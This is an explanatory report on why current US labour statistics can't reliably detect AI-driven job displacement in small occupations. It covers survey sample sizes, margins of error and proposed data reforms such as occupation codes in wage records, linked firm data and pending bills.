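According to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees* (2026) on modernising the household survey, the survey has about 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%. The report adds that one respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago.

This matters most for small groups such as the young software developers in the payroll studies. BLS does not publish figures for ages 22 to 25, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* lists 129,000 software developers aged 20 to 24 in 2024 and 742,000 aged 25 to 34. Taking all of the younger group and a tenth of the older one gives roughly 200,000 people. The survey therefore reaches about

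200,000 ÷ 3,500 = 57

of them in a month. Suppose that 5% are unemployed, somewhat more than the 3.3% for developers of all ages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. That is about three respondents, and one more would raise the rate by almost two percentage points. At the 90% confidence level, which BLS often uses, the margin of error is

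1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 57) = 0.047

or 4.7 points either way. The true rate could be close to zero or close to 10%. Even this is probably too optimistic, because the survey samples neighbouring households together, and neighbours tend to be alike.

Detecting a change is harder still, because both months' estimates have a margin of error. If the estimated rate was 5% in one month, it would have to reach about 14% in a later month for the difference to be statistically significant. If the true rate rose to 14%, the survey would miss the change about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase, the true rate would have to rise to about 20%.

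Combining a year of surveys adds limited precision because many of the answers come from the same people. A household takes part for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four, so twelve months of answers come from about 190 different young developers rather than 680. The annual margin of error is between 1.4 and 2.6 points, depending on how much people's situations change from month to month.

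| | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from young developers | 57 | About 680, from 190 people |
| Margin of error on a 5% rate | ±4.7 points | ±1.4 to 2.6 points |
| Later rate needed for a significant rise | 14% | 7 to 9% |

The number of employed young developers is just as uncertain. With 57 respondents, a monthly estimate of 200,000 has a margin of error of about 44,000, or 22%, which is larger than the 19% gap between exposed and less exposed young workers in the ADP study.

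The Bureau of Labor Statistics can publish figures for even smaller groups. Its *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) generally allows a monthly rate for any group of more than 75,000 people, which is now about 21 respondents. Web developers had an unemployment rate of 10.6% in 2025, compared with 2.2% for computer programmers. But there were only 74,000 web developers in the labour force, and in a typical month the survey reached about 21 of them, two of whom were unemployed. The annual rate could therefore be off by three to six points, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to AI.

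Figures for small occupations will have to come from records that employers already keep, because a survey large enough to produce them would be impractical. To detect a rise from 5% to 6% between two months, BLS would need about 2,800 young developers in each month's sample, 50 times as many as now. It would have to interview about 3 million households a month to find them.

### Response rates and budgets

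The survey's first problem is its response rate, which fell from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years. Interviewers' visits are also becoming more expensive. BLS and the Census Bureau want to let people answer online, but people may give different answers on a web form than to an interviewer. If they understood a question about looking for work differently online, for example, the unemployment rate could change when the labour market had not.

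To measure such effects, BLS proposes running a second survey of about 40,000 eligible households alongside the official one for around 18 months, then adding those households to the official sample. The plan would cost about $60 million a year, roughly a twelfth of BLS's 2024 appropriation. With 100,000 households instead of 60,000, the survey would reach about 95 young developers a month, and the margin of error on their unemployment rate would fall from 4.7 points to 3.7. The extra money is worth spending for the survey as a whole, but it would not let the survey track displacement in single occupations.

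The response rate of Britain's neglected Labour Force Survey fell to about 17% in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual unemployment estimates that autumn. BLS cites the experience of Britain, Germany and Canada as evidence that a new method should run in parallel with the old one before replacing it.

So far, the American agencies have only run smaller tests. One in 2025 covered 16,000 respondents, and The Census Project's *FRN Following Up on the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) reported that the Census Bureau was taking comments on the next one until July. Money has been short for years. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calculated that BLS's funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by more than 20% from its 2010 peak. Bloomberg Law's *US Jobs Household Survey Size to Be Cut Amid Budget Constraints* (2024) reported a plan to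 reduce the sample by 5,000 households starting in 2025. The cut has evidently not taken effect, since BLS gives the 2026 sample as 60,000.

Interruptions to data collection are a further risk. The government shutdown prevented collection for October 2025, so the annual figures for that year average eleven months.

The headline figures may still be accurate. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that falling response rates put data quality at risk, but that BLS had met its precision goals. BLS also notes that a low response rate is a poor predictor of bias, because bias depends on whether the people who don't answer differ from those who do.

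### Occupation and hours on wage records

The most useful reform would be to add occupation and hours to the wage records. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, asked a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 to add occupation, so one could see which jobs are growing or shrinking. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) covered the hearing.

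Official statistics would also need to record hours worked, because total pay doesn't show whether someone has less work or is earning less per hour. Suppose a translator's pay falls from $12,000 a quarter to $9,600. She may have gone from 480 hours at $25 an hour to 384 hours at the same rate, or she may still work 480 hours but at $20.

With both items, a state could count how many people under 26 started work as translators each quarter, and follow those who left. It could see, for example, that one became a van driver on lower pay and another has no job in the state. It could also make better use of unemployment claims. According to Equitable Growth, California's tracker showed that claims had risen among highly exposed workers who were well educated, worked in technology or worked in San Francisco. A rise in programmers' claims is hard to interpret without the total number of programmers,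 which wage records with occupations would supply.

A few states, including Alaska and Washington, already ask employers to report workers' occupations, and Washington also collects hours. A national change would be slow because the states run unemployment insurance. Each would have to change its forms and perhaps its law, or Congress would have to require the change. Most of the work would fall on employers, who would have to give every job a code and update it when people change roles. Large firms could do this through their payroll software, but a restaurant with six staff would find it harder.

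The codes would also contain errors. Even ADP lacks job titles for many employees, and employers could fill a compulsory field with vague answers such as "associate". States would need to check a sample.

Privacy is the more serious objection. A file with each person's name, employer, pay, occupation and hours would be valuable to debt collectors, immigration officers and thieves. Federal rules already restrict who may see wage records, and federal agencies get them through agreements with the states. Wider use for research would require the same limits on access, and any published totals would have to cover enough people to hide individuals.

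Britain has a cheaper compromise. Each April its statisticians draw a 1% sample of employee jobs from tax records and ask the employers for occupation, pay and hours. An American version would include about 2,000 software developers aged 22 to 25, instead of 57. The margin of error on the estimate of how many there are would fall from 22% to under 4%, and employers would have no extra paperwork for 99% of jobs. Yearly data would be slow, but the sample could be spread over four quarters if employers accepted that.

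Private payroll data already provide some of what is needed to track displacement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) uses ADP records to publish employment indices by age and occupation, updated monthly. The indices show, for example, that employment is now growing faster among the youngest home health aides than among older ones. But ADP's customers are not a representative sample of employers, and the company could stop sharing its data.

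Even perfect wage records would omit the self-employed. A translator who loses her job and goes freelance disappears from the records, just like one who stops working. That is presumably one reason Palagashvili also wants a prompt measure of new one-person businesses.

### Linking firms' AI use to their workers' records

Data on occupation and hours would show which jobs are disappearing, but not whether AI is the cause. Palagashvili also proposes linking firms' survey answers about AI to their later hiring and wages. The Census Bureau could do most of this without a new survey, since it runs the business survey that asks about AI and already uses state wage records to match workers with employers.

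Suppose that accounting firms using AI employed 1,000 people under 26 before they adopted it and 930 two years later, while similar firms without AI went from 1,000 to 980. The relative fall is

1 − (0.93 ÷ 0.98) = 5%

Comparing firms in the same line of work, as in the Danish study of chatbots, makes it harder to mistake a general slump for an effect of AI.

Firms that adopt AI may already differ from the rest, but wage records go back years, so a researcher can check whether the two groups were hiring at the same pace before adoption. The records do not fix the business survey's low response rate or its changing questions. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked the Senate subcommittee for standard definitions. Any linked data would need these, and they would cost little.

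The legal obstacles are smaller than for wage-record reform, because the Census Bureau would hold both sets of data and no employer would have to report anything new. The Bureau's confidentiality law allows only sworn staff and approved researchers to see identifiable answers. The states would still have to agree to this use of their records, and if one large state refused, the data would have a big gap.

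European statistical offices collect some of the data needed to track displacement. Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, coordinates a yearly survey that asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use AI. The share using AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Countries with good employment registers can link firms' answers to their workers, but others would have to build the registers first.

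### A survey of how workers spend their time

Neither reform would show how work changes inside a job. That requires surveying workers about how long they spend on each task, then repeating the survey later. The answers would also supply the hours per task that O*NET lacks.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill sponsored by Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, would add federal survey questions about how people use AI at work and which occupations it affects most. The household survey already carries extra modules. PolicyRisk's *Proposed Revision of Information Collection; Contingent Work Supplement* describes one planned for July 2026, with 24 questions on work that people find through apps and websites. The questions cover the past four weeks and include how many days per week and hours per day people spent on this work. A module on AI could use the same format, listing an occupation's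 main tasks and asking how many hours people spent on each, with and without AI.

The sample would be large enough only for big occupations, since it would include about 500 accountants but only 26 interpreters and translators. If the weekly hours people spend on a task typically differ from the average by ten, a figure invented for illustration, the module could detect a change of about one hour among accountants, but the change would have to be at least four and a half hours among interpreters and translators.

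Asking about tasks in the monthly survey would also be difficult because, according to the Census Bureau, one person generally answers for everyone in the household. A mother may know that her son is a programmer and works full time, but she can't say how many hours he spends correcting code that AI wrote. Interviewers would have to reach each worker separately, which would cost more and lower the response rate. BLS's American Time Use Survey interviews one chosen person about a whole day, but it records paid work largely as a single activity. Breaking that activity into tasks might be easier than adding a long module to the monthly survey.

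The EU tried a simpler version in 2022, when its labour force survey asked workers how much of their time they spent using digital devices, reading, calculating and doing physical work. Because the survey ran just before ChatGPT came out or very soon afterwards, repeating the questions would show how work has changed since, though the activities are so broad that the answers would miss a good deal.

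### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies could supply data on what people use AI for, the information that surveys collect least reliably. A statistical agency could receive totals from several companies and weight them to represent the workforce, instead of relying on what each company chooses to publish. The PREPARE Act would take a more modest step by encouraging businesses to voluntarily share data on their adoption of AI.

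Weighting requires knowing users' occupations, which chat logs do not contain. The agency would need to ask a sample of users what their jobs are, with their consent, and link the answers to their usage. Anthropic did this with about 9,700 of its own users. Suppose that in such a sample 40% are programmers, who average 20 work conversations a week, and 60% are clerks, who average five. The raw average is

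(0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 5) = 11

If there are nine clerks for every programmer in the workforce, the weighted average is

(0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5

But that still describes users, not workers. If 90% of programmers and 50% of clerks use AI, the average over all workers is

(0.1 × 0.9 × 20) + (0.9 × 0.5 × 5) = 4.05

The 90% and the 50% have to come from a worker survey, so company data can add detail to it but not replace it.

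Collecting usage data from AI companies raises serious problems. Conversations can contain medical details, legal advice and clients' secrets, so companies should send counts rather than text. Businesses that buy AI through an API may have contracts that forbid sharing even counts, and AI companies may regard their usage figures as trade secrets. Each company also uses its own model to classify conversations, so a statistical agency would have to require a common method and test it whenever a model changed. If reporting is voluntary, a company can stop whenever it finds the results embarrassing.

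Better usage data would still be a poor measure of displacement, because dismissed workers no longer appear in it. It would be most useful for choosing which occupations to examine in the wage records.

### Faster revision of occupational codes

All these proposals depend on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which the government last revised in 2018 and plans to revise again in 2028. The household survey did not adopt the 2018 codes until 2020, and the occupational programme finished the change in 2021. If surveys adopt the next version at the same pace, an occupation that emerged in 2019 would first appear in the job counts around 2030.

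That delay hides new work more than lost work. If translation agencies replace translators with people who correct machine translations, the official figures may show no change, because both jobs have the same code. If the correctors are instead counted in a miscellaneous category, translators will seem to be disappearing even though some have only changed job title.

Revising classifications more often would make trends harder to follow, because each change breaks the series. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new industry classification in January 2025, it warned in *Employed people by detailed industry and age* that the figures were not strictly comparable with those for earlier years. Narrower codes would also each contain fewer respondents. The monthly sample includes only 26 translators, and splitting them into two occupations would produce estimates too imprecise to use.

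As a compromise, statistical agencies could keep the main occupation codes stable for ten years and add provisional codes beneath them every year or two. Interviewers already record job titles and duties in people's own words. If the agencies kept those words, software could recode old answers whenever the list changed. Coding one year's answers under both the old and new lists would show how much of a trend came from the revision. The provisional codes would be more useful in wage records, which cover millions of workers, than in the household survey.

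The International Labour Organization is also revising its 2008 international classification, which European countries use. Unless the two revisions are coordinated, the new codes will make the crosswalks between American and foreign data harder to maintain.

### Where the bills stand

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and work introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026. The best known is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*, it would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled positions that result from AI. The Department would publish the totals.

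Asking employers about unfilled positions improves on existing layoff counts, though a company that takes on more work and never considers hiring would probably report nothing. GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and employers would have the same reasons as now to exaggerate or conceal its role. Penalties for false reports would not help much, because a manager may not know what the firm would have done without AI.

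The PREPARE Act would do more for measurement. Besides the survey questions, it would set up a research hub in the Labor Department, let the Department hire AI experts, and have it track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Adding occupations to wage records would probably be worth more than any of these measures, but the bill, as Roll Call describes it, does not do that.

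Neither bill appears close to passing. The Warner-Hawley bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee on 5 November 2025, the day it was introduced. Banks introduced his in December 2025, and it had a subcommittee hearing the following July. On 3 August 2026, the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, showed one AI bill as enacted, on intimate images published without consent. In late October, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported a new bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, a trigger that depends on the household survey.

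States are moving faster. New York's legislature passed an AI Labor Information Act that would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, and supporters were still urging the governor to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counts three states that make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs. If each state defines a job lost to AI differently, their counts can't be added together.
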